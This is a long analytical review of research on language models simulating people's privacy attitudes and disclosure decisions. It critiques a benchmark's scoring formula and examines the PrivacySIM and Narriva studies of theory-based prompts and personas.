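The text of *Misplaced Confidences* doesn't give the two disclosure rates behind the 36-point difference, but the higher rate can't exceed 100%, so the lower one can't exceed 64%, and the ratio between them must be at least 1.56. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students answered 80.8% of intrusive questions when they knew that their profile would appear on a campus website, but only 61.5% when a random half of the profiles would appear, a ratio of 1.31. They disclosed less when fewer people were likely to see the answers, apparently because they had less control.

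### What a perfect copy would score

The next table applies the printed formula to the human results themselves.

| Human experiment | Result | Ratio | Score for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards | 52.1% against 9.7% | 5.4 | 68 |
| Casual or professional page, 200 students | 28% against 17% | 1.65 | 55 |
| Peer norms | 27% more disclosure | 1.27 | 53 |
| Control over publication, 134 students | 36 points more disclosure | at least 1.56 | at least 55 |

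A simulation that reproduced all four results exactly would average roughly 58. The simulations in the benchmark averaged 56.14 across all eleven behaviour tests. An average of 56 can combine greatly exaggerated effects with reversed ones, so being close to 58 doesn't show that the simulations are nearly perfect. A faithful simulation of these experiments would not score near 100, so the 44-point gap doesn't measure how far the simulations are from human behaviour.

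On these four experiments, simulated people who ignored every cue would score only about 8 points apart from those who responded exactly as humans did. A gain of 3 points is therefore a sizeable change in how simulated people respond, but it could as easily overshoot the human result as approach it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash probably overshot the human effect on the casual-page test, where it scored 76.14 with demographic facts alone. Li and colleagues present this score as an example of high simulation quality. Under the printed formula, it implies a ratio of about 11 between honest answers on the casual page and those on the professional page. With 100 simulated people per version, 100 honest answers on the casual page and 9 on the professional page would produce exactly this score. The human ratio was 1.65, or 1.98 by the question-by-question average. Even against the larger figure, the simulated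 effect is too big by a factor of almost 6, while a simulation that ignored the page's design would be off by a factor of 2.

Several passages in the same paper describe a different rule. The main text says that scores reflect the published direction and magnitude. In the appendix, the descriptions of five behaviour tests say that closeness to the published result indicates better alignment. These are the gift cards, the casual page, both peer-norm tests and a test of what people pay for privacy when they buy batteries. (The appendix scores the battery test by the average premium that people pay, so the ratio formula doesn't obviously apply to it at all.)

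If closeness did count in those tests, a perfect copy of the gift-card result would score 100 instead of 68. The worked example in the main text suggests that it didn't count. In that example, 70% of simulated people disclose on the casual page and 50% on the professional one, a ratio of 1.4. The human ratio is 1.65, so a rule based on closeness should give 1.4 a high score, but the text says only that this "yields a score above 50". Checking the released evaluation code would settle this, because its scoring function produced the published scores.

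The personas may account for part of any mismatch, whichever rule applies. Li and colleagues drew the personas for the behaviour tests from US internet users in general, but the gift-card shoppers were all women, and the students in the control experiments averaged about 21 years old. A model that simulated a retired man perfectly might still choose differently from those participants.

### The privacy-policy link

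The formula can produce a larger effect than any found in the four human experiments above. With attitudes fitted to the test, adding a privacy policy link to the sign-up page raised the number of simulated people who gave real details from 0 to 79 of 100. The largest difference in the human experiments was 42 percentage points, for the gift cards.

The ratio here is 79 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and the formula has no rule for this case. If the code treats the ratio as infinite, the score is capped at 100. If it adds one person to each count to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio is 80 and the score is about 98. The code could also return 0 for an undefined ratio, which would score one of the strongest responses in the benchmark as a complete failure.

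Li and colleagues don't give the published figure that this result is supposed to match. For this test, the appendix requires only that the effect go in the right direction, so 2 real sign-ups without the link and 3 with it would also count as a match and score 54.

When almost no one answers honestly, the score can also depend on a single person. With general privacy attitudes, 99 or 100 of the 100 simulated people gave false details in each version. If the only honest person saw the link, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0 and the score may be 100. If that person saw the page without the link, the ratio is 0 ÷ 1 and the score is 0.

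A few results like the policy link could account for the entire advantage of personas with fitted attitudes. These personas led the next-best type on behaviour tests by only 1.9 points, and raising one test from 50 to 100 raises the average of eleven tests by 4.5 points.

The starting number of admissions also matters for the frame, which reduced shoplifting admissions from 21 to 10 of 100. Suppose a banner about other participants leads five more people to confess. Starting from 21, the ratio is 26 ÷ 21, or 1.24, and the score is 52. Starting from 10, the ratio is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5, and the score is 54. The more secretive population scores 2 points higher even though the banner persuades the same number of people. Some of the frame's gain on behaviour tests could therefore have arisen without any greater sensitivity to the situation.

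### A ratio upside down and a score above 95

For the control test, the appendix defines the ratio as disclosure under low control divided by disclosure under high control. It also counts a ratio above 1 as matching the published direction, which it describes as more disclosure under explicit control. These contradict each other, because more disclosure under high control makes the ratio smaller than 1.

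The error may be only in the table. If it is also in the code, the test penalises correct simulations. A simulation that reproduced the 80.8% and 61.5% from the earlier control experiment would have a ratio of 0.76 and score 38, while one with the two percentages swapped would score 53. That 15-point difference changes an average of eleven tests by about 1.4 points, nearly half the gain from the frame.

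Li and colleagues warn against using simulated people as stand-ins for users in safety testing, partly because some simulations reversed the control effect. If they identified these reversals from scores based on the upside-down ratio, those simulations may have been the ones that behaved like people.

The abstract's claim of scores above 95 on "some behavior tests" is also puzzling, since the only such score in the text is GPT-5's 96.71 on a coherence test. A high score means almost opposite things on the two kinds of test. On the coherence test, 96.71 means that the simulated links between privacy concern, trust, risk and disclosure differ from the published ones by an average of 0.016. On a behaviour test, the same score would require about 74 times as many disclosures in one version as in the other, for example 74 and 1 with 100 people per version.

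The abstract may use "behavior" loosely to mean anything simulated people do. If some behavior scores are above 95, they are poor evidence that the frame makes models realistic, since none of the four human experiments reports an effect close to that size.

### What the scores still support

A behaviour score still shows whether a simulation got the direction of an effect right (above 50) or wrong (below 50), except possibly in the control test. That can be enough for a designer who only wants to know whether a privacy-policy link makes people more or less willing to use their real names. The designer would need the score for that test, because an average above 50 can include several tests where the simulation got the direction wrong.

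The attitude and coherence results are better supported, since both formulas compare the simulation with human data. Li and colleagues also found that moderate changes to the tolerances left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. They did not test the behaviour formula or its cap of 100 in this way. If the cap were 10, for example, a perfect copy of the gift-card result would score 87.

Converted with these formulas, the frame's other effects were small. A gain of 3.36 points on a correlation test means the simulated correlation moved about 0.017 closer to the published one. The average loss of 1.85 points on attitude tests corresponds to 0.04 of a standard deviation. The largest average loss for any type of persona, 6.81 points for plain biographies, corresponds to about 0.14 of a standard deviation.

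Comparisons between the two prompts are also still valid, because the same rule applied to both. The frame changed what simulated people did, and on average it raised the behaviour ratios. But a higher ratio is an improvement only if the simulation was underreacting before. On the casual-page test, a rise from 1.5 to 2 and a rise from 11 to 15 each add about 3 points, but the first would bring simulated people close to the 1.98 that John and colleagues report, while the second would take them even further from it.

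Researchers can separate the two cases without running new simulations. Li and colleagues promise to release every simulated answer, so others can calculate the ratios under each prompt and measure how far they are from the human ones. Measuring the distance between logarithms would treat a ratio twice the human one and a ratio half the human one as equally far off.

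## PrivacySIM: each theory as a separate instruction, tested on 1,000 people

Li and colleagues tested both theories in a single instruction and scored only group results. In PrivacySIM (released in May 2026 and later revised), Flemings and Annavaram gave each theory its own instruction and compared every simulated answer with that of the real person behind the persona. None of the instructions raised accuracy by a full percentage point in any test, and the bounded rationality instruction usually lowered it.

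### The people and the questions

The 1,000 people come from five published surveys, 200 from each. Each person answered ten questions, or seven in the group-chat survey, for a total of 9,400 answers.

| Survey | Respondents | What they rated | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbots | Adults in China | How acceptable it is for relatives, doctors, government agencies or the chatbot's provider to see their health information | 5 steps |
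| Agent permissions | US adults | Whether an imagined assistant in 2049 may share certain data with an app | 4 steps |
| ChatGPT histories | US users of ChatGPT | How appropriate a described use of their conversations is | 0 to 100 |
| Group chats | People worldwide | Agreement with statements about chatbots in group chats | 5 steps |
| Conversational agents | International, many in Europe | How often they have shared ten kinds of personal data with a chatbot | 5 steps |

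Only the last survey covers what people have done, and it relies on their memory. The others collect opinions or hypothetical choices. One of the group-chat statements concerns understanding how chatbot providers protect data, which is hardly behaviour. Flemings and Annavaram call all of this privacy behaviour, but PrivacySIM mostly tests whether a model can predict some of a person's survey answers from their other answers.

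The personas contain up to three kinds of information copied from the surveys: demographics, past experience with AI tools, and stated privacy attitudes. Demographics were not published for two of the five surveys, so comparisons across all five omit demographics. The categories are loosely defined. In the health survey, "experience" includes a past disclosure decision, namely whether the person gave the chatbot personal information and why. In the group-chat survey, "attitudes" are mainly beliefs about which messages and profile details a chatbot can read.

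### What counts as a correct answer

Flemings and Annavaram convert each answer to a number from 0 to 1. A prediction is correct if

|predicted answer − real answer| ≤ 0.15

Neighbouring answers are 0.25 apart on a five-step scale and 0.33 apart on a four-step scale, so the model has to match the answer exactly on both. On the 0-to-100 scale, it can be up to 15 points off. The final score is the average of the five surveys' accuracies.

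Under this strict rule, predicting "Yes, but ask me next time" for a person who chose "Yes, always share" is as wrong as predicting "No, never share". In the survey on agent permissions by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, participants split almost evenly between the two kinds of yes. When they recognised that a task needed the data, they chose "always" 42% of the time and "ask me next time" 47% of the time.

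Of the nine models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 40.4% accuracy when its personas included experience and attitudes. Without a persona, it scored 36.3%. Random guessing would score between 20% and 23%.

Flemings and Annavaram also tested a much simpler method, which predicted the most common human answer to each question for everybody. It was right 48.8% of the time, more often than any model. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in all five surveys, by one percentage point on group chats and by more than 13 on health chatbots and ChatGPT histories. They point out that the comparison is unequal because the simple method uses real answers to the same questions, including those of the people it is predicting. Including a person's own answer matters little when hundreds of people answered the question. It could matter more for the ChatGPT scenarios, which vary in seven details, so few people may have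 rated exactly the same one.

The benefit of a persona also depends on how strict the rule is. These are Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores under different tolerances:

| Tolerance | No persona | Experience and attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5% | 34.4% |
| 0.15 | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.25 | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| 0.50 | 85.9% | 83.9% |

With a persona, the model got more answers exactly right, but the share of answers that were off by more than half the scale also rose, from 14% to 16%. If near misses count as correct, the persona barely improves accuracy.

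### Three frames

The privacy calculus frame describes a deliberate calculation:

1. List the benefits the person would see in sharing, such as convenience, time saved or better personalisation.
2. List the risks, such as losing control of the data, embarrassment or trouble with an employer.
3. Weigh them in light of the person's attitudes and experience.
4. Lean towards acceptance if benefits clearly dominate, towards refusal if risks do, and towards a conditional or middle answer if they are close.

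The bounded rationality frame describes someone who rarely thinks through every risk. This person asks whether a request looks like something they usually allow, whether it is the default, and whether everyone else seems to use the service. The frame lists shortcuts such as "the system asked, so it probably needs it", and explains satisficing and the privacy paradox. It also says that people tend to accept requests that feel familiar from their earlier use of AI, even if their attitudes are cautious, and tend to refuse those that feel unfamiliar or intrusive. The frame is much closer to the theory than Li and colleagues' combined frame, although it doesn't mention present bias.

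A third frame uses protection motivation theory. Rogers developed it in 1975 to explain how frightening messages lead people to protect themselves, and researchers now often apply it to information security, according to *Influencing factors of information security behavior among college students*. The theory holds that people judge a threat by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. They also judge their ability to cope by whether a protective step would work, whether they could carry it out, and what they would have to give up to do so.

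In the frame, a person refuses when the threat is serious and they have a good way of coping with it. They accept when the threat is minor, or when it is serious but they feel unable to prevent it or would lose too much by refusing. A visitor to the coupon page may dread having their phone number sold but sign up anyway because they believe every shop already has it. Privacy calculus can represent this resignation only as a small additional risk.

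The theory can also include the rewards of risky behaviour. *Examining antecedents of parents' privacy concerns and mindful sharenting behaviors*, a paper on parents who post about their children online, counts these rewards as part of the threat assessment. The PrivacySIM frame mentions benefits only as something a person gives up by refusing.

All three frames describe a choice between accepting and refusing a request. This fits the agent permissions but fits other questions less well. A person recalling how often they have told a chatbot about their religion is not making a decision, and agreeing with a group-chat statement often means objecting to the chatbot.

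### What the frames did to accuracy

Flemings and Annavaram tested the frames on Gemini 3 Flash and on Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model with downloadable weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five surveys.

| Model and persona | Standard prompt | Privacy calculus | Bounded rationality | Protection motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no persona | 37.07 | 36.20 | 35.61 | 37.58 |
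| Gemini 3 Flash, experience | 39.32 | 39.20 | 38.05 | 39.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, attitudes | 38.60 | 38.81 | 39.49 | 39.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, both | 40.27 | 40.28 | 39.95 | 40.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no persona | 35.85 | 35.66 | 34.20 | 35.87 |
| Gemma 4 31B, experience | 37.81 | 35.90 | 35.45 | 37.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B, attitudes | 38.04 | 38.09 | 37.98 | 37.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B, both | 39.04 | 37.96 | 37.67 | 38.31 |
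| Average change | | −0.49 | −0.95 | −0.19 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. With 9,400 answers, chance can easily move a score by half a point, and by more if one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. Only seven of the 24 framed scores differ from the standard prompt's by more than a point. All seven are lower, and five of them are for bounded rationality. "No gain" is a fair summary for privacy calculus and protection motivation, but bounded rationality probably lowered scores somewhat, especially with Gemma.

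### Why the same text for everyone may not help

Suppose one persona describes a woman who tells chatbots about her health and another describes a man who never would. Adding the same paragraph to both prompts gives the model no new information about how the two people differ, so any difference in its predictions still has to come from the personas.

The paragraph might instead make everyone a little more willing to share. But if every prediction moved up one step, the correct ones would become wrong, and only those that had been exactly one step too low would become correct. In the tolerance results for the three surveys with five-step scales, about 39% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right and about 33% were off by one step in either direction. Even if all of those one-step errors were on the cautious side, moving every answer up a step would lower accuracy from about 39% to about 33%.

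A fixed frame could still improve accuracy. Predicting the most common answer for everyone also ignores individual differences, yet it would have raised the best model's accuracy by eight points. A frame could get part of that gain by moving the model towards the usual answer on each question, but it would need to include information about those answers, for example that people readily let a doctor see their health data but not a government agency. General remarks about benefits or shortcuts aren't that specific. They may still shift group tendencies slightly, as the population-level gains from Li and colleagues' combined frame suggest.

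A fixed frame can also affect people differently if it refers to their personas. The familiarity rule in the bounded rationality frame, for example, should make a model predict more acceptance for frequent users of AI and more refusal for people new to it. Wu and colleagues found that people who use AI more are more willing to share data, but Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models already underestimate how much some heavy users care about privacy. If so, the rule makes that error worse. Breaking down the frames' results by AI use would show whether the losses come from heavy users.

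### Thin personas, noisy answers or redundant advice

Flemings and Annavaram favour another explanation for the low scores, which is that the personas lack the information needed to predict privacy decisions. Wu and colleagues' results support this. They had OpenAI's o3-mini predict whether a person would always or never share an item. Given the person's demographics, AI use and privacy attitudes, much as in PrivacySIM, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less than the 69.3% it would have scored by predicting "share" every time. Adding the person's decisions on one to four earlier requests raised accuracy to 77.7%, and adding all available earlier decisions raised it to 85.1%.

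These figures aren't comparable with PrivacySIM's 40.4%, because Wu and colleagues left out both "ask me next time" options. Their full system also used the decisions of similar people, but this added little at the end, when accuracy was 84.4% with only the person's own history.

The models seem to lack a person's past decisions rather than detail in general. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions on other subjects. The models' answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own, compared with 0.15 when the models had only demographic facts. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had several older models fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote a set of Facebook posts. More posts did not reliably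 reduce the error, and the models often stayed near the middle of the scale for people with extreme personalities. By contrast, *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports more consistent gains from a person's earlier answers to the same survey. Fawaz and colleagues build their personas from past privacy decisions for much the same reason.

Thin personas explain the low accuracy better than they explain why the frames failed. If the frames failed because the personas contained too little information, they should have done better with fuller personas. But averaged over the three frames and both models, adding a frame lowered accuracy by 0.6 points both with no persona and with one that included experience and attitudes. Even the fuller personas may have been too thin to settle this.

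Accuracy is also limited because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites models of individual people with an accuracy of about 0.72, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predict their later ones. People's own consistency on that measure must therefore be about 0.82. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so 0.82 isn't a ceiling for PrivacySIM, but it shows that a perfect score is unrealistic.

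Noise is unlikely to be the main problem, however. If people had answered the permission questions mostly at random, their past decisions could not have predicted the rest with 85% accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of participants either allowed or denied every request about entertainment. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% were this consistent, so decisions in those areas may be harder to predict because people's answers vary more between requests. The choice between "always" and "ask me next time" is probably noisier than the choice between yes and no, and PrivacySIM requires both to be right. Noise would make it harder to detect a gain from a frame, but it wouldn't by itself turn a gain into a loss.

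Another possibility is that models already reason as the theories describe, which would make the frames redundant. Flemings and Annavaram publish a summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning about mental-health data when it was given no persona. The model chose to simulate a generic person with moderate attitudes, then considered consent, confidentiality and who would receive the data. This is reasoning about social norms, with no list of benefits and almost no use of shortcuts. However, one summary from one model is weak evidence.

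Redundancy fits the privacy calculus results for Gemini 3 Flash, where accuracy barely changed in three of four cases. It doesn't fit the bounded rationality results, because redundant advice shouldn't change accuracy. Accuracy alone can't show whether a frame was redundant, so it would help to count how many individual answers each frame changed. If the calculus frame changed almost none, it was redundant, but if it changed a fifth of them and accuracy stayed the same, it corrected some answers and made others wrong.

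The lack of individual information seems to be the best overall explanation. It explains why the frames didn't help and why Wu and colleagues got large gains from a handful of past decisions. It doesn't fully explain the losses under bounded rationality, for which the familiarity rule is the most likely additional cause.

### What did make a difference

Adding experience and attitudes raised accuracy by about three points on average across the models. Demographics alone helped least, but on the three surveys that include them, combining all three kinds of information gave the best results, with 44.8% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the health survey, however, every kind of persona made the predictions worse.

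Past experience alone usually predicted answers better than attitudes alone. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, since attitudes may mislead a model about what people do. But the advantage was only 0.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash, and attitudes did slightly better than experience for Gemma 4. The explanation also fits poorly with surveys that mostly record opinions, which contain little behaviour for attitudes to diverge from. If the paradox were the problem, the bounded rationality frame, which warns the model about it, should have helped when the persona contained only attitudes. It helped Gemini 3 Flash by 0.9 points but did not help Gemma 4.

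Some people were harder to simulate than others. Flemings and Annavaram sorted respondents by stated privacy concern and experience with AI, and averaged results from four of the strongest models.

| Privacy concern | AI experience | No persona | Experience and attitudes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | 33.9% | 42.4% | 8.5 |
| Medium | Medium | 39.9% | 41.5% | 1.6 |
| Low | Low | 36.0% | 39.3% | 3.3 |
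| High | High | 33.9% | 37.3% | 3.4 |
| Low | High | 35.4% | 36.5% | 1.1 |

With personas, the models did worst on the two groups of heavy AI users. Without personas, they did worst on the two groups with high concern, apparently because they predicted what an average person would do. The measure of experience is crude (for example, a written answer about how someone uses AI counts as zero), but the hardest group stayed the same when Flemings and Annavaram moved the boundaries between groups.

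Heavy users may be hard to predict because a questionnaire describes them badly, not because they are unpredictable in themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and claims not to worry about privacy could still have firm limits that no question in the persona covers. In Wu and colleagues' study, where the model had seen past decisions, the fifth of users it predicted best reported slightly more AI use than the fifth it predicted worst, though the difference was not statistically significant.

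Larger models and longer reasoning made little difference. With experience and attitudes in the persona, GPT-5.4 scored 38.8% at low reasoning effort and 39.3% at medium, while its smaller version scored 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.1 points, and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models beat the smaller by 0.9 points. Without a persona, the smaller GPT and Gemini models scored higher than the larger ones, so the larger ones gained a little more from the personal information. The strongest of these models now have successors, which may use that information even better, but they can't deduce from a persona information that the survey didn't collect.

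## Narriva: the theories as templates for describing a person

In PrivacySIM, Flemings and Annavaram gave the model the same paragraph of theory for every person, so the theory gave no information about how one person differs from another. Fawaz and colleagues used the theories differently in March 2026. In their system, Narriva, a model reads a person's past answers about privacy and writes a persona under headings taken from a theory. Another model then predicts the person's other answers from that persona. The prediction prompt is the same for every theory, so a theory can affect the prediction only through the persona.

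### From past answers to a persona

Narriva sets aside some of each person's answers for testing and uses the rest for writing, in up to three rounds:

1. Gemini 3 Flash reads the writing answers and an empty template, and produces five drafts of the persona. A high temperature makes the drafts differ.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, answers the same questions from each draft. Narriva keeps the draft that reproduces most of the person's real answers.
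3. A model looks at the wrong predictions and writes feedback on how to correct the draft, shorten it and make it more general.
4. Gemini 3 Flash writes five new drafts from the best one and the feedback, and the cycle repeats unless a draft already gets every answer right.

Suppose a draft describes a person as never sharing their location, but that person was happy for an emergency service to have it. The feedback would include this error, and the next draft might make an exception for emergencies.

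The drafts are compared on the same answers they were written from, so a draft that simply listed those answers would win. Requiring short, general descriptions discourages this, but only the answers set aside for testing can show whether a persona generalises. Fawaz and colleagues found little improvement on those test answers after the second round.

### The templates, filled in for an invented person

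The basic template requires a concise account of the logic behind a person's decisions but does not specify its form. The theory templates start with the person's characteristics and usual behaviour, then divide the account into labelled fields.

The privacy calculus template has context fields for how a person's willingness to share depends on the type of data and who receives it. A risk field records how the person judges risk, for example from expert opinion, their own feelings or what their peers do. Another field lists the benefits that attract them most. The last field, decision strategy, is either compensatory, meaning a large enough benefit can make up for a risk, or non-compensatory, meaning the person has limits that no benefit can override. The template can therefore include people who don't really weigh risks against benefits, even though the theory describes them badly.

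The bounded rationality template is less flexible. It tells the model that biases and shortcuts shape the person's decisions, "not a rational cost-benefit analysis". Its context fields cover how the person responds to the wording of a request and to the recipient's apparent authority or friendliness. It then asks for the person's dominant biases, the emotional triggers that override deliberation (such as excitement about a new feature), and their main shortcut. Narriva also has a template for protection motivation theory.

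Take an invented woman called Tessa, who has made five decisions. She let her supermarket track her purchases in return for discounts, kept the default settings on a smart speaker, and gave her email address to a quiz app that her friends were using. She refused to give a weather app her location, and she refused to let a game read her contacts. These are two personas that a model might write for her:

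| Part of the template | Privacy calculus | Bounded rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Shares purchases and email address easily, location reluctantly and contacts never; trusts her supermarket more than small app makers | Agrees more readily when a request is worded as a saving and comes from a familiar name |
| View of risk | Goes by what has happened to her friends | Present bias: a discount today counts for more than nuisance texts next month |
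| What moves her | Discounts and saved time | Fear of missing out when her friends already use something |
| How she decides | Compensatory, except for contacts, which she refuses at any price | Keeps the default setting |

Now her supermarket launches a coupon service with location tracking switched on by default. The calculus persona suggests she would switch it off unless the coupons were generous, while under the bounded persona she would leave it on. Both descriptions fit all five of her decisions, but they don't show whether she kept the speaker's settings because she had weighed them or because she never looked. The template supplies the missing reason with an assumption from its theory.

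A finished persona can therefore contain something like a frame for one person. "Keeps the default setting" guides how the prediction model reasons about Tessa, while another persona might prompt the model to look for a limit the person won't cross.

### What the personas predict

Fawaz and colleagues tested Narriva on five surveys. Three are general privacy surveys of US adults that the Pew Research Center ran. Another is about whether a smart-home assistant may share particular data with other services, and the last is about how willing people are to provide biometric data for continuous identity checks online.

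The table shows how much the basic template shortened each person's history. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, usually words or parts of words. The last three columns give the population match, which is 1 minus the total variation distance, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Survey | People | Tokens, raw answers | Tokens, basic persona | Match, basic | Match, bounded | Match, calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
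| Smart assistants | 1,737 | 8,920 | 431 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Pew 2014 | 607 | 1,738 | 296 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Pew 2019 | 4,272 | 2,291 | 399 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Pew 2023 | 5,101 | 3,243 | 453 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Biometric data | 830 | 3,006 | 395 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The personas were 80 to 95% shorter than the raw answers and predicted individuals about as well. They outperformed a model given only general privacy norms by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the survey. The benefit comes from the person's history, since the choice of template changed the population match by at most 0.02.

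Accuracy about individuals was highest on the smart-assistant survey, at about 85%. This is not comparable with the 40.4% that the best model scored in PrivacySIM, because Fawaz and colleagues dropped neutral answers and reduced the rest to "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A coin toss would therefore score 50%.

Some of these questions are also easy to predict. Of 54 people asked about sharing thermostat history with an entertainment service, 47 found it unacceptable, so predicting "unacceptable" for everybody would be right 87% of the time. Narriva was right about 50 of the 54, and its four errors cancelled out, so the population match was perfect. Sharing sleeping hours with a fitness service was harder to predict, because some people want the health analysis and others consider the data too private. Narriva was right about 41 of 58 people on this question, and the population match was only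 0.75, so nearly all of the errors must have gone in the same direction.

Personas can also answer questions from a different survey. Personas written from the 2019 Pew data matched the 2023 population slightly better (0.84) than those written from the 2023 data (0.81). However, Fawaz and colleagues used only 2019 personas that had been at least 70% accurate about the person they described, and didn't filter the 2023 ones. Personas from 2014 reached only 0.73 on the 2023 survey, perhaps because people's views and technology had changed, or because the 2014 survey asked more about attitudes.

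### Past behaviour or attitudes

The data used to write a persona affected accuracy much more than the theory used as a template. On the smart-assistant survey, personas written from past behaviour predicted a person's other decisions with up to 88.4% accuracy (the paper's abstract gives 87%), compared with 71.0% for personas written from attitudes alone. Fawaz and colleagues suggest this gap may reflect the privacy paradox.

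Another possible explanation is the amount of material, since the behaviour personas drew on an average of 116 answers per person and the attitude personas on 16. The behaviour questions were also more like the test questions. "Behaviour" in this survey means rating hypothetical cases of data sharing, and the test consists of more such cases with a different type of data, recipient or purpose. Someone's view on sharing sleep data with a doctor may predict their view on sharing it with a fitness service because the questions are nearly the same, not because behaviour reveals more than attitudes do.

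The biometric survey is better evidence because its attitude personas drew on 62 answers per person and its behaviour personas on only 12. Even so, the basic behaviour personas were 63.3% accurate, while the attitude personas reached only 59.9% with the best template for each person.

Those 62 answers include both sides of the privacy calculus. For each of 15 types of biometric data, people rated how much it would improve security and how risky it would be to disclose. If willingness to share depends on benefit and risk, these 30 ratings should predict it well. They may predict it less well here because a persona of about 400 tokens can't hold them all. Giving the model the raw ratings would show whether the problem is the theory or the compression.

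Past answers of either kind don't make everyone predictable. In the smart-assistant survey, more than 40% of people had over 90% of their test answers predicted correctly. The figure was only 50% for one participant in the 2014 Pew survey, whom Fawaz and colleagues call Participant B. This person avoided social media because they considered it insecure, often searched for their own name online, and switched between real names and pseudonyms. Participant A, for whom 83% of answers were predicted correctly, clearly distinguished very sensitive data, such as health records and location, from data that mattered less, such as taste in media.

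### Does each person have a best template?

Average accuracy hardly depends on the template, but the most accurate template differed from person to person. On the smart-assistant survey, the basic template was most accurate for 38% of people, bounded rationality for 24% and privacy calculus for 23%, which leaves about 15% for protection motivation theory. Fawaz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people decide in different ways.

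Even if all four templates were equally good for everybody, each would score best for about 25% of people by chance. The shares for bounded rationality and privacy calculus are almost exactly that. The basic template's 38% is too high to be explained by chance, but it could mean that this template is slightly better for people in general, or that it wins the ties.

Chance can have a large effect on these scores. Each person answered about 160 questions in this survey, and the paper gives two figures for the share used for testing in this experiment, a fifth and a half. With a fifth, a template that is right 85% of the time will typically score about 6 percentage points too high or too low for any one person. With half, the error is still about 4 points. Four personas written from the same answers may well differ in accuracy by less than that.

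The problem is worst on the biometric survey, where 12 of the 15 questions about willingness to share are used to write a behaviour persona, leaving only three for testing. Choosing the best template for each person raised accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. But if four templates suited every person equally well and were each right 63.3% of the time, with independent errors, choosing whichever scored highest on the three questions would raise the apparent accuracy to about 89%. Real personas of the same person share many of their errors, so luck would add less than that, but it could easily account for the 13-point gain.

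Ties may also explain why bounded rationality was the best template for 60 to 80% of people in four of the five surveys when personas were both written from and tested on behaviour. Fawaz and colleagues see this result as support for the theory, because people rely on shortcuts when they act. But if the template really were better for so many people, it should also have a clear lead on average, and its population match was about the same as the basic template's. With three test questions, several templates will often tie. In the example of four equally good templates, one that won every tie would count as best for 44% of people, and for more if the personas made the same errors.

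Choosing each person's template on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this luck. When Fawaz and colleagues did this, choosing a template for each person did not help personas written from behaviour. It did help personas written from attitudes on some surveys, including the biometric one.

That gain is real but may have little to do with the theories. The questions used to choose a template are about behaviour, which attitude personas otherwise lack information about. If three drafts make someone sound too cautious and the fourth doesn't, a few behaviour questions will pick out the fourth, whatever its headings. A useful control would be to write four personas with the basic template and choose among those. If that helped as much, the gain would come from choosing among several drafts.

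Fawaz and colleagues also limited the comparison of theories to one round of writing, so these personas are the best of five drafts and were not revised using feedback. More rounds would probably not change much, but their results show some improvement in the second round.

Outside privacy, theory-based descriptions have had mixed results. In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025), Joshi, Ren and colleagues had a model explain each of a person's past answers and added the explanations to the persona. On opinion questions, free-form explanations raised GPT-4's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.7%, and explanations based on personality traits, values, beliefs about the world or life experiences did about as well (53.5 to 54.4%). On film ratings, free-form explanations lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 24.8%, while those based on a theory of values raised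 it to 39.9%. A theory can therefore help with some tasks, but privacy decisions so far look more like the opinion questions, where theory added little over free-form explanations.

### Why use a template that adds no accuracy?

Fawaz and colleagues value the theory templates mainly because people can read and correct them. Someone who wants to know why an assistant shared their location can't be expected to search through hundreds of past decisions. Free-form descriptions are short enough to read, but each has a different structure. With a template, the user can go straight to "recipient trust" and change the entry.

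The basic persona was 83% accurate and the calculus persona 82%, which Fawaz and colleagues explain by their having the same content in different words. However, their two descriptions of Participant A differ slightly in content. The basic version puts purchasing habits among the less critical data, while the calculus version rates them "somewhat sensitive". The structure helps here, because Participant A could spot and settle this difference more easily in a field on data sensitivity than in the middle of a paragraph. But the calculus version is more than twice as long, so its savings would be smaller than those in the table above, which are for the basic template.

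Research on recommender systems makes a similar case. According to *SteerEval* (2026), recommenders that use written profiles are usually about as accurate as others, and their main intended benefit is that users can inspect the profiles. Getting users' edits to change the recommendations takes further work. *CLEAR* (2026), which describes a deployed recommender with editable profiles, reports randomised evidence that the system's methods for finding, placing and ranking items all contribute to whether users get more items that match the interests they add.

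Users may not notice what is wrong with a persona even if they can read it. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which people's judgment of how well a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well the profile performed. Narriva's personas can also include details that no survey answer supports. Participant B's bounded persona contains the prediction that B "will spend hours" on a website for correcting personal data, but the only history it includes is that B had information removed or corrected.

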